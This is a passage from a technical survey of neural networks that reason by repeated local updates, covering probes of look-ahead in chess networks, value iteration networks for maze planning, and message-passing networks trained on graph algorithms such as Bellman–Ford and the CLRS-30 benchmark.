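Both the recurrent networks and language models solve fewer puzzles as the rating rises. But this may be because higher-rated puzzles contain rarer patterns, in which case a network could fail on them even with enough computation. A puzzle's rating doesn't set a minimum number of iterations the way the length of a bit string does. A better test would rank puzzles by how many positions a fixed search program examines before it settles on the right first move, then check whether the network takes more iterations on puzzles where the program examines more positions.

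### Pictures of a move emerging

Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the readout after each iteration, as they had for mazes. In their main example, Black is to move. After the first iteration every square has the same score, and the scores hardly change until the fourteenth. By iteration 15, high scores have appeared on a black rook, several squares it could move to, the black queen, and a square from which the queen would give check. The rook's score then rises above the queen's, and finally one of the rook's destinations scores higher than the others.

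Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the network as "considering" these moves, but they also say that an algorithm is much harder to extract from the chess pictures than from those for the other tasks. Any classifier that is at first undecided between several answers would produce a similar sequence. The pictures show candidate moves and an eventual choice, but search also requires a way to compare the candidates, and the pictures don't show how the network does this. It could use what happens after each move, or only how often similar moves were right in similar-looking training positions.

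The readout could not show the difference because it gives only one score for each square and does not represent the opponent's reply or the position after a move. It also does not pair pieces with destinations, so two bright pieces and three bright destinations could stand for up to six moves. The blank pictures before iteration 15 are just as ambiguous. Training in 2021 scored only the final answer, so the state may have changed a great deal before the readout could decode it.

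A network with no repeated layers can also go through a succession of candidate moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move ranking at each layer of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine whose network is a 15-layer transformer with separate weights in every layer. In one puzzle, queen moves ranked highest at the input, captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9 and a rook move at layer 12, before the network settled on the correct knight sacrifice. Across many positions, the ranking was almost unrelated to the final one until the last few layers. The network reordered the moves, following recognisable rules of thumb, rather than steadily narrowing a list.

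### Squares and positions

In a maze, the network computes on the same cells that a route can pass through, so information spreading between neighbouring cells explores possible routes. In chess, a move leads from one whole position to another, and each square is only part of a position.

A local rule can solve games too, if each of its cells is a position:

- A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
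- It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) applies this rule to 4 × 4 Go, working backwards from finished games to mark positions as won or lost. The rule is almost as simple as dead-end filling. But chess has about 10⁴⁷ legal positions, with roughly 30 moves available in each, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no network could give every position its own cell.

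If only one piece moves, it is enough to track which squares it can reach. A convolutional block could find the fewest moves a knight needs to reach a square by repeatedly marking every square one knight's move away from those already marked, much as it could spread through a maze. Once the opponent replies, however, pieces move, capture and block one another, so the available moves change after every turn.

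To explore chess positions, a network with one cell per square would therefore have to store hypothetical positions in the numbers it keeps at each square. The networks of Bansal and colleagues keep 512 numbers per square, and the input format uses twelve, so they could hold 42 positions at once in that format. This is enough for the 30 or so positions after one move, but not for the 900 or so after each possible reply. A network could pack positions more tightly, or it could follow one line of play at a time and reuse the space, as many chess programs do. At one position per iteration, though, it would examine only a few dozen positions before its accuracy peaked.

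A network could also look ahead without storing complete positions. For example, one number at a square might indicate that a white knight could arrive there in two moves, and another that Black could then capture it. The architecture doesn't rule out such a scheme, but none of these studies shows that a trained network learned one.

Results from another board game suggest that the fixed size of the chessboard is only part of the problem. Palma, Santos and Dias (2025), in *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks with recall to play a simple war game on 5 × 5 maps and tested them on maps of up to 12 × 12. Performance fell as the maps grew, and extra iterations made no difference. Even the best recurrent network did worse than an ordinary feed-forward one. Palma and colleagues suggest that learning transfers more directly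 from small mazes to large ones than from small battles to large ones. They also note that their networks had only 1,100 training steps, compared with 700,000 for the game-playing system AlphaZero, so too little training could explain the result.

### How to test for look-ahead

Researchers have found better evidence of look-ahead in Leela's network. Sandmann and colleagues summarise three tests that Jenner and colleagues applied to it in 2024, using puzzles in which the winning line runs through the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move:

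- They altered the board slightly so that the network's answer changed, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. Copying the square where the player's next move would land had an unusually large effect.
- They cut a single attention link that carries information from that square to the landing square of the first move. This made the correct first move much less likely.
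- They trained a simple readout to predict the player's next move from the network's internal state. In a repetition by Sandmann and colleagues, it was right for up to 90% of the puzzles that the network had solved.

Together, these tests show that the network represents a later move of the winning line and uses it to choose the first move, but they do not show that it compares that line with others. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke a newer Leela network's computation into simpler components and identified those that mattered most to each of its two preferred moves. On average, only about 7% of these components mattered to both moves, so the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel.

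Processing candidate moves in parallel falls short of playing them out. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29%, behind a pawn capture at 36%. When Lin and colleagues removed one of White's pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 92%. A program that tried the move and examined the resulting position would have found the checkmate in both cases. Leela's network evidently judges moves at least partly from learned features of the current board.

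A network can also look ahead when its final answer is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles that Leela's network solves in an intermediate layer but gets wrong at the end, and the three tests still detected look-ahead in them. The last layers had shifted towards safer moves, and when they pushed the network away from such moves, it solved 72% of the puzzles. The recurrent networks' failures on hard puzzles therefore don't prove that they never look ahead.

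None of the studies of recurrent networks on these puzzles reports tests of this kind. More recent work with repeated blocks has focused on other questions. Labovich trained single-layer looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums, and found that performance followed the predictions of a theory of stable iteration, which covers when repetition gives a usable answer but not how the network chooses a move.

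*Chess-World-Model* (2026) studies chess networks that are recurrent in a different sense. They read a game move by move and keep track of the board, which a network would also need to do to explore future positions. The largest models were almost perfect on real games but still made errors on games of random moves. A network exploring future positions would have to update the board correctly after bad and unusual moves too, since it would need to examine those moves to reject them.

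The natural next experiment is to repeat the three tests on the recurrent puzzle solvers after every iteration, much as researchers have located plans inside an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. If iteration extends look-ahead, the opponent's reply should become readable from the network's state at an earlier iteration than the player's next move, and moves further ahead should take more iterations still. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) separates puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move from those in which all three moves land on different squares. Puzzles with three different squares would make a stricter test, because a network could often guess an immediate recapture from the pieces that already guard the square.

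## Value iteration networks: shortest routes from local updates

A maze, unlike chess, has few enough positions for a network to give each one its own cell. Each cell can store a number that rates its position, and a local rule can revise these numbers until moving toward higher ones leads to the goal. Value iteration, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, is such a rule. It finds shortest routes even in mazes with loops, where dead-end filling fails. Since 2016, several groups have built it into neural networks.

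### The Bellman update

In a maze, a state s is a cell and an action a is a move to a neighbouring cell. The immediate reward for taking action a in state s is r(s,a), and P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s'. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value of a state is the highest total of discounted rewards that an agent can expect to collect from there.

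The Bellman update computes a state's value from the current values of the states that could come next:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]

The sum runs over all possible next states s'. A sweep updates every state once, all at the same time. Value iteration repeats the sweep until the values stop changing.

Here is a small maze with one loop, which runs around the wall in the middle:

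```
S . . . G
# . # . #
# . . . .
```

Suppose every move succeeds and has a reward of −1, and let γ be 1 for now. All values start at 0, and the goal's value stays at 0. Each sweep sets every open cell except the goal to the highest value among its neighbours, minus 1. The grids below leave out the minus signs.

```
Sweep 1          Sweep 2          Sweep 3
1 1 1 1 0        2 2 2 1 0        3 3 2 1 0
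# 1 # 1 #        # 2 # 2 #        # 3 # 2 #
# 1 1 1 1        # 2 2 2 2        # 3 3 3 3

Sweep 4          Sweep 5
4 3 2 1 0        4 3 2 1 0
# 4 # 2 #        # 4 # 2 #
# 4 4 3 4        # 5 4 3 4
```

After five sweeps, every number is the true distance to the goal, and a sixth sweep changes nothing. Moving from the start to the neighbour with the lowest number at each step gives the route 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, straight along the top.

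The important choice is at the second cell of the top row, where the loop begins. From there, the goal is three moves away along the top and seven around the other side. After two sweeps, all of this cell's neighbours have the value 2, so the values do not yet show which side is shorter. After the third, the neighbour on the short side still has the value 2 and the others have the value 3.

The final numbers are the tags that Moore's flood would produce if it started from the goal. Value iteration keeps recomputing every cell instead of tagging each one only once, as the flood does, so it can also handle moves that carry different penalties or sometimes lead to the wrong cell. On a graph whose edges have lengths, the same update gives the Bellman–Ford algorithm.

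### Plans of k steps

If all values start at zero, after k sweeps each state's value is the best return any k-step plan can achieve from that state. This is true for k = 0 because a plan with no steps earns nothing.

Suppose that after k − 1 sweeps, each state's value is the best expected return over k − 1 steps. The first action of a k-step plan earns an immediate reward and leads to a state with k − 1 steps left. For each action, the Bellman update averages the previous sweep's values over the possible next states, discounts the average and adds the immediate reward. It then takes the maximum over actions, which is the best expected return over k steps. When outcomes are random, a plan is a rule that can choose each action after seeing the results of earlier ones.

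The bottom-left open cell of the example shows this. The goal is five moves away, so every three-step plan adds up to 3, and the cell holds a 3 after the third sweep. From the fifth sweep on, it holds a 5, because steps after reaching the goal add nothing.

With four possible moves at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of five moves. Five sweeps compare at most 20 moves per cell, because each sweep reuses the best results of the previous one. This is dynamic programming, and whether it counts as search is debatable.

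### Convergence from any start

With a discount below 1, the initial values do not matter in the long run. Suppose two sets of values, V and W, differ by at most D in any state. For a given action, the immediate reward is the same and the average next value differs by at most D, so the totals in brackets differ by at most γD. The maximum of several totals cannot change by more than the largest change among them, so after one sweep V and W differ by at most γD.

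The update is thus a contraction with factor γ, and repeating it converges to the same fixed point from any starting values. The error shrinks at least tenfold every 22 sweeps when γ is 0.9, but the same reduction can take 230 sweeps when γ is 0.99.

A lower discount γ speeds up recovery but makes distant cells harder to tell apart. With a reward of −1 per move and γ at 0.9, a cell at distance d has the value −10(1 − 0.9^d), which quickly approaches −10. Near that value, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about a millionth apart, so beyond roughly 140 steps rounding hides which of two neighbours is closer to the goal. With γ at 0.99, the limit is about 1,200 steps.

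### Side by side with dead-end filling

On the maze above, dead-end filling stops after one round. It fills only the bottom-right cell and leaves the loop open.

| | Dead-end filling | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in each cell | Open or filled | A number that depends on the distance to the goal |
| Answer on this maze | 10 cells, including the whole loop | The shortest route, 5 cells |
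| Rounds or sweeps on this maze | 1 | 5 |
| What determines that number | Depth of the deepest blind alley | Distance from the goal to the farthest cell |
| Effect of a longer route | None | More sweeps |
| Wrong values at the start | Can remain for good | Disappear |

As with flooding, neither method is always faster. If the route is short and one blind alley is very deep, value iteration gives the right move from the starting position while most values in the alley are still wrong.

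Value iteration also handles open starts, because its calculation does not use the start. The finished values give a shortest route to the goal from every cell.

### The update as a network

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, observed that a sweep of value iteration has the form of a convolutional layer followed by a maximum. Moves lead only to nearby cells, so the expected next value is a weighted sum of nearby values, which a convolution computes. The layer has one channel for each action, and the maximum across channels at each cell gives the new values. These go back into the same layer, so K passes perform K sweeps.

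*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) gives the update in a form that comes, in slightly adapted notation, to:

Q(s,a) = Σ [uₐ(s' − s) R(s') + wₐ(s' − s) V(s')]

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

The sum runs over the cell s and its neighbours. A small convolutional network computes the reward map R from the image of the maze. The filters uₐ and wₐ act as the transition probabilities. After the last sweep, a final layer maps the action scores Q at the agent's position to a move.

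The designers build in the local connections, the maximum over actions and the repetition, while the network learns the rewards, the filters and the final layer. The training examples only show which moves lie on shortest paths, so nothing directly requires the numbers in V to be values. DT-Net has much less built in, with no maximum over actions and no reward map.

Tamar and colleagues tested the network on square grids with randomly placed obstacles, where an agent could move in eight directions. For each grid size, they trained it on 5,000 maps, with seven shortest paths on each, and tested it on new maps of the same size. A run succeeded if the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

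| Grid | Sweeps K | Value iteration network | Ordinary convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 36 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grids, the value iteration network predicted single moves slightly less accurately than the fully convolutional network but completed many more routes. Tamar and colleagues explain that its errors fell on less important parts of the route. Some may not have been errors, because an open grid often has several shortest paths and the training data label only one move as correct.

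Weight tying helped here too. On 16 × 16 grids, giving each sweep its own weights lowered the success rate from 99.3% to 95.6%, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data.

### Walls that only discourage

The network applies the same filters at every cell, so its internal model allows every move everywhere, even into walls. Tamar and colleagues found that the network learned to give obstacles a strongly negative reward, which lowers the value of routes through them.

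*Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) explains why this workaround fails on larger maps. Suppose each move carries a penalty of 1 and entering a wall adds 20. Crossing a wall one cell thick takes two moves, for a total penalty of 22. On small maps, every detour may take fewer than 22 moves, so the network correctly goes around. On a larger map, the detour may take 40 moves, so the network steers into the wall. Training on small maps does not push the network to learn a larger penalty. The paper reports that such modules, when trained by trial and error, did not transfer to larger maps as readily as their shared weights suggest.

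Their remedy gives each cell c a learned number p(c) between 0 and 1 that controls how much value passes through it. In its simpler version, the update is

V(c) = max( V(c), max over neighbours n of [p(c) V(n) + (1 − p(c)) r(c)] ).

If r is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and p is 0.9 in open cells and 0 in walls, then an open cell at distance d from the goal gets the value 0.9^d, and walls stay at 0 however long the detour around them. Networks of this kind trained on small maps learned to navigate much larger ones.

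Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, tested more directly whether a trained value iteration network computes values. They trained one on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of cells, some move into a wall scored at least as high as a possible move. The agent also got stuck at cells with higher values than all their neighbours. Correct values peak only at the goal, because every other cell has a neighbour that is one step closer to it.

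Ishida and Henriques built CALVIN, a network that also learns whether each move is possible and passes value back only through possible moves. The share of cells where a move into a wall outscored a possible move fell to 1.6%. On new 15 × 15 mazes, CALVIN reached the target in 99% of runs, compared with 76% for the original design, whose results varied widely between training runs. Value iteration networks are therefore named for what their architecture can compute, and one has to check whether a given network has learned to do it.

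### Replacing the maximum

Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, took the opposite approach and removed structure by replacing the maximum with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit whose learned gates control what it keeps and overwrites. They tested both networks on mazes with a random share of the walls removed, so most of the mazes had loops. On 15 × 15 mazes with four directions of movement, their network found a shortest path from 99.2% of cells, compared with 93.9% for the value iteration network.

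The value iteration network fell further behind with less training data, trailing by 7.5 percentage points with 10,000 training mazes and by 2.6 with 100,000. If its built-in structure helped it generalise, the structure should have helped most when data were scarce. Lee and colleagues conclude that a good path planner does not need the network's built-in assumptions, though they note that difficulties in training it could be hiding some benefit. Its accuracy often swung up and down during training.

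The result shows that a local rule can learn to choose the shorter side of a loop without a built-in maximum. The rule need not be value iteration, because none of the 150 numbers in each cell of the gated network has to be a value. Ishida and Henriques also compared this network with CALVIN on their own mazes. The gated network reached the target in 91% of runs, and CALVIN, which adds structure where the gated network removes it, did better.

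### Thousands of sweeps

Values spread only one cell per sweep, so long routes require deep networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, report that a 30-layer value iteration network (VIN) solved fewer than 10% of 25 × 25 mazes whose shortest path exceeded 120 steps. A 300-layer version was hard to train and also did badly. Their Highway VIN adds shortcuts between layers and trains successfully with up to 300 layers.

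Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, went much further with DT-VIN, a network unrelated to DT-Net. It computes separate transition weights for each cell from the 3 × 3 patch of maze around it, so walls can block movement. Computing them takes only 324 weights, shared across all cells and sweeps. The table gives the share of test mazes in which each network reached the goal, by the length of the shortest path.

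| Network | 35 × 35, 200–300 steps | 100 × 100, up to 600 | 100 × 100, 600–1,200 | 100 × 100, 1,200–1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | 0% | 45.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gated network | 0% | 75.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway VIN | 54.4% | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DT-VIN | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

DT-VIN used 5,000 layers on the largest mazes, and its routes were almost always the shortest possible. The other networks did best with 600 layers, or could not run with more because of memory limits. If a network moves values one step per layer, 600 layers are too few for routes longer than 600 steps, so some of the zero scores are due to depth alone.

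Two changes to training made this depth possible. The first scores the network's answer at every tenth layer, starting at the depth equal to the shortest path's length. This length must be known during training, but not afterwards. Scoring all the layers worked worse than scoring only the last, presumably because it penalises early layers for lacking information that cannot have reached them. The second change turns the transition weights into probabilities, which cannot magnify differences between values. Without it, the gradients grew out of control and training failed completely. Bear and colleagues found similar growth in prefix-sum networks.

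Wang and colleagues showed that very deep networks can learn long routes, but they did not test logical extrapolation, because they trained a separate DT-VIN for each maze size. Training even a 600-layer DT-VIN for 35 × 35 mazes used 53 gigabytes of graphics memory. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (Zhao, Xu and Wong, 2022) avoids much of this memory use by calculating gradients at the fixed point of the Bellman update, as implicit networks such as PI-Net do. The memory and time needed to compute the gradients then no longer grow with the number of sweeps.

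### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent rules have settings that do not depend on the size of the maze. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a wave spreads backwards from the goal and reaches each cell at a time equal to the cell's distance from the goal. With the same settings throughout, the rule found a shortest path in all 100 tree mazes at each of three sizes, up to 240 cells on a side. Dead-end filling would give the same answers on tree mazes, but the rule's design shows that it uses the wave. The distance-like layer in the small model of Hoover and colleagues fills in at almost the same pace, reaching a cell at distance d after d + 1 updates.

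Building a planner into the architecture also helped in *Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning* (2026), where errors stayed low on mazes more complex than those in training. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, despite the similar name. Its agent cannot observe its state directly, and a set of neural networks represents the value function because a table would be too large to store. The method does not use local updates on a grid.

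Training can also replace the sweeps. Han, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Compact Bellman-Grounded Cognitive Maps for Cost-Aware Navigation*, trained a network on a single fixed map to score each move towards any goal. Training pushes the score of a move towards its cost plus the lowest score from the next cell, so the scores approximately satisfy the Bellman equation. The agent then takes the move with the lowest score.

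On 40 × 40 grids with moves of varying cost, the agent reached every goal, and its routes cost about 5% more than the best ones. On a 60 × 60 grid, they cost 12.4% more. Han and colleagues treat the scores as a ranking of moves, not as exact remaining costs. Their agent prefers cells it has not yet visited. Without that rule, it reached the goal in only 84% of runs on the 40 × 40 grid, because it could go in circles. With exact costs, it could not circle, since each step to the best neighbour would reduce the remaining cost by the cost of that step.

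## Message-passing networks trained on graph algorithms

A grid is a graph in which every cell has the same small number of neighbours and, in most mazes, every step has the same length. In a road network, junctions have different numbers of neighbours and roads have different lengths, so a convolutional filter, which has one weight for each direction, does not suit such a graph. Message-passing networks extend local update rules to these graphs. Researchers often train them to carry out textbook algorithms, which makes it easy to compare each of a network's steps with the correct one.

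### Message passing and Bellman–Ford

Each node v has a state h(v), a short list of numbers. A round of message passing updates all the states at once:

h(v) ← U( h(v), combine over neighbours u of M( h(v), h(u), w(u,v) ) )

Here w(u,v) is the weight of the edge between u and v, such as the length of a road. M is a small network that computes a message from each neighbour, and U is another that computes the new state. The aggregator takes the sum, mean, minimum or maximum of the messages, so the rule works for any number of neighbours in any order. If every round uses the same M and U, the network is weight-tied and each round is one iteration.

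The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes the distance from a source node to every other node by repeating

d(v) ← min over neighbours u of [ d(u) + w(u,v) ].

Each node also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0, so it can keep its current value. The source starts at 0 and all other nodes start at infinity. Each update is a round of message passing in which M adds two numbers, the aggregator takes the minimum and U returns the result unchanged.

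Here is a graph with five nodes, where S is the source:

```
S–A 4    S–B 1    A–B 2
A–C 1    B–D 3    C–D 2
```

| Round | S | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In round 2, A drops from 4 to 3 because the route through B is shorter than the direct road. C updates at the same time, using A's old value, and gets 4 + 1 = 5. C falls to 4 in round 3, and a fourth round changes nothing. After k rounds, each value is the length of the shortest route with at most k edges, just as k sweeps of value iteration give the best k-step plans.

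### Simple steps need fewer examples

A large enough feed-forward network can represent any function that a message-passing network can. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) argue that the two differ in how many examples they need. Their explanation, which they call algorithmic alignment, is that a network learns an algorithm from fewer examples when each of its modules has only a simple step to learn.

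Suppose a network has n modules, and replacing each module i with a function fᵢ would make the network carry out the algorithm. Let C(fᵢ) be the number of examples that module i needs to learn fᵢ to within an error ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The network aligns with the algorithm at the value M if

n × (largest C(fᵢ)) ≤ M.

A small M means good alignment. For shortest paths, the modules of a message-passing network need to learn only one Bellman–Ford update, while a feed-forward network that receives the whole graph at once must learn the entire loop over rounds, nodes and neighbours.

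According to the theorem, M examples are then enough for the whole network to learn the algorithm, with ε and δ growing by at most constant factors. The theorem holds if the modules train one after another, each with correct labels for its own step, and if small changes in the data have only limited effects on what the modules learn and compute. For the task of summing the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, the resulting bound on the number of examples is on the order of ℓ² times larger for a feed-forward network than for a message-passing one. Both figures are upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that the feed-forward network needs that many more examples.

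Xu and colleagues trained whole networks on final answers only. They made sure every network fitted its training data perfectly, so differences in test accuracy reflect generalization. When the task was to find the two objects farthest apart in a set, message-passing networks scored above 90%, while a network that processes each object separately and adds up the results scored 21%. In a game that amounts to finding a shortest path with unknown costs, doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the accuracy of a four-round message-passing network by 23%, but raised the accuracy of the network that processes objects separately by only 0.2%.

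The game also shows that alignment does not determine which algorithm a network learns. Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds to solve it, but networks with four rounds scored 94%, compared with 95% for networks with seven. Xu and colleagues attribute the four-round result to alignment with an optimized version of Bellman–Ford.

Message passing failed on subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero. A network that passes every possible subset through the same small module scored 98%. Exhaustive search was built into the architecture, so the module only had to learn to check a single subset.

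### Why a minimum extends to larger graphs

The alignment theorem covers new examples of the same kind as those in training, so it doesn't explain success on larger graphs. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first examine the small feed-forward networks inside M and U. With the usual activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, such a network's output soon becomes a straight line as its inputs move beyond the training range in any direction. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and observed it in others. A network that has learned to add two numbers can therefore keep adding correctly when the numbers get larger, provided its training data varied in every direction, but one that has learned a curve will give wrong outputs beyond the training range.

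With a minimum aggregator, the message d(u) + w(u,v) is linear, so a network that learns it can extend it to distances longer than those in training. With a sum aggregator, the message function M and the update function U have to compute the minimum. For example, M can turn each candidate distance x into 10^(−x), and U can take minus the base-10 logarithm of the sum. Candidates of 5 and 6 then give 4.96, which is close to the minimum. But both functions are nonlinear, so networks that approximate them well in training will fail on longer distances. The method also becomes less accurate as nodes gain neighbours, since ten candidates of 5 give 4 instead of 5.

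Experiments on shortest paths support this explanation. Building a minimum into the network made little difference on familiar graphs but greatly reduced errors on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and edge weights. The proof covers only a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. In the shortest-path experiments, errors were lowest after training on graphs of intermediate density. Xu and colleagues suggest that very sparse or very dense graphs let a network learn a degenerate solution. Tree mazes, which are as sparse as a connected graph can be, let DT-Net succeed with a rule that cannot compare two routes.

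### Training on every step

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković, Ying and colleagues trained weight-tied networks to imitate an algorithm's individual steps. After every round, the training loss compared the network's outputs with the true state of the algorithm. For Bellman–Ford, these outputs were each node's current distance from the source and its predecessor, the neighbour before it on the best route so far. The network also learned when to stop, and it learned breadth-first search, which marks the nodes that the source can reach.

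The training graphs had 20 nodes and came from seven families, including trees, grids and random graphs. The table gives the share of nodes with the correct final predecessor. A maximum aggregator can compute a minimum if the messages change sign.

| Aggregator and training | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| Mean | 93.2% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Sum | 80.5% | 52.1% | 37.3% |
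| Maximum, without breadth-first search | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Maximum, without intermediate steps | 95.6% | 85.9% | 78.8% |

The maximum aggregator generalized to larger graphs far better than the others, as the later theory predicts. Veličković and colleagues conclude that supervising the algorithm's intermediate steps helps, and on 100-node graphs the fully supervised network scored ten points higher than the one trained without them. But on graphs of 20 and 50 nodes, the network that learned only the steps of Bellman–Ford did no better than the one trained without steps. Much of the benefit evidently came from learning breadth-first search at the same time, which shares part of its procedure with Bellman–Ford.

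When trained only on trees, the network found 97% of predecessors in 100-node trees but only 64% in graphs made of four dense clusters. When trained only on random graphs, it found 86% in the clustered graphs and 63% in trees. In a tree, only one route leads from the source to each node, so a network can identify which neighbour leads back to the source without using edge lengths.

### Steps or final answers

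The maze networks were trained only on finished masks, so DT-Net could learn dead-end filling even though a flood algorithm had produced the masks. Training on an algorithm's intermediate steps removes much of this freedom, because a network that gives the correct Bellman–Ford distances after every round cannot be filling dead ends. But this requires knowing the algorithm in advance, and a network's agreement with the steps is weaker evidence of what it discovered if it was trained to match them.

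Scoring a network on the final answer at every step can lead it to guess instead of learning an algorithm. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes looped networks trained to decide whether one node could reach another. Some were scored on the final answer after every iteration. On paths of 12 edges, these networks were right 65–70% of the time after a single iteration, which can carry information across only one edge. They had probably learned to guess from clues such as the density of the graph, and they failed on longer paths even with many iterations. Networks scored only at the end did not take this shortcut. Training on the true steps of breadth-first search would not encourage such guessing, because the correct marks after one round depend only on immediate neighbours.

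Training on final answers is also difficult because gradients have to pass back through many rounds. Cutting them off after a few rounds saves memory, as in progressive loss. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reports that this does more harm the farther information has to travel. Densely connected networks could be trained with gradients that covered only a few rounds. Factor graphs, which connect each variable only to the constraints it appears in, transferred better to larger problems but needed gradients that covered more rounds.

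### Thirty textbook algorithms

CLRS-30 is the standard benchmark for neural algorithmic reasoning, the training of networks to execute algorithms. It contains thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, covering sorting, searching, string matching and geometry as well as graph problems. Networks train on inputs of at most 16 items and are tested on inputs of 64. The benchmark also records each algorithm's intermediate states, called hints, which a network may use in training.

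Many of these algorithms use dynamic programming. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, argue that researchers had studied one class of algorithms after another separately because nobody had examined the link between message passing and dynamic programming closely enough. One important difference between algorithms is where they store the answers to subproblems. Bellman–Ford stores one distance per node. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the distances between all pairs of nodes, stores one per pair and considers each node k in turn as a stop on the way:

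D(i,j) ← min( D(i,j), D(i,k) + D(k,j) )

This update involves three nodes at once, which an ordinary message between two nodes does not capture well.

FloydNet, which Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) introduced in *FloydNet*, keeps a state for every pair of nodes and updates it through all possible third nodes in parallel. It averages 96.64% on CLRS-30. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, built a network with the same pair states that raised the score further without using hints:

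| Network | Average score | Hints in training |
|---|---|---|
| FloydNet | 96.64% | On 10 of the 30 tasks |
| Mohsenvand, one network per task | 97.04% | None |
| Mohsenvand, one network for all tasks | 97.20% | None |
| Mohsenvand, settings chosen for each task | 97.98% | None |

Mohsenvand made some of the choices behind the last score after seeing results, so the other two are fairer comparisons. The benchmark's scores are also more lenient than the maze scores, because many of them give credit for individual parts of an answer. If a network had an independent 97% chance of getting each of 64 nodes right, it would get the whole graph right only about 14% of the time.

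Updates to pair states are not strictly local, unlike those in the maze networks. Each iteration can join two routes found earlier, so L iterations can cover routes of up to 2^L edges. Narrow convolutional filters rule out this doubling for prefix sums. However, the network must store a state for every pair of nodes and compute an update for every triple, so a graph of 1,000 nodes needs a million states and a billion combinations per iteration.

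### Solving for the final state

Most of these networks need to know how many iterations to run. Georgiev, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning*, removed this requirement. Once a CLRS-30 algorithm has found its answer, another step leaves the answer unchanged, so the finished state is a fixed point. Their network uses a numerical solver to look for a state H that satisfies

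H = P(H, graph),

where P is a round of message passing. As in PI-Net, the solver can take larger jumps than the rounds themselves. It stops when the state has almost stopped changing, and nobody has to tell the network how many steps the algorithm takes, either in training or afterwards.

A fixed point can be the wrong answer. In breadth-first search, a marked node stays marked and also marks its neighbours. If every node is marked, another round changes nothing, even if the source cannot reach some of them. The algorithm gives the correct answer because it starts with only the source marked and adds no more nodes than it must. Its result depends on the starting state, so it is not path-independent. In the theory of programming languages, the meaning of a loop is likewise its least fixed point, the one that includes nothing beyond what the loop's definition requires. Georgiev and colleagues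 use this theory to justify taking the first state that passes the solver's test.

They compared their network with an ordinary one that ran for the true number of steps in both training and testing. Neither used hints.

| Algorithm | Ordinary network | Equilibrium network |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Insertion sort | 27.1% | 86.9% |
| Binary search | 94.7% | 59.0% |
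| Depth-first search | 16.9% | 40.6% |
| Strongly connected components | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| Average of ten algorithms | 71.4% | 75.4% |

The equilibrium network was also about 22 times faster at sorting, where the textbook algorithm takes many small steps. It was slower on Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search, which already update all nodes in parallel. The poor result on binary search came from overfitting to the way the benchmark presents the problem, and redesigning the task largely fixed it.

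### When low training loss guarantees Bellman–Ford

High scores on larger graphs suggest that a network has learned an algorithm but do not prove it. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that a network with a minimum aggregator must implement Bellman–Ford if its loss on a few small graphs is close enough to the lowest possible.

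Their simplest example is a single round with five adjustable numbers, a, b, c, q and e:

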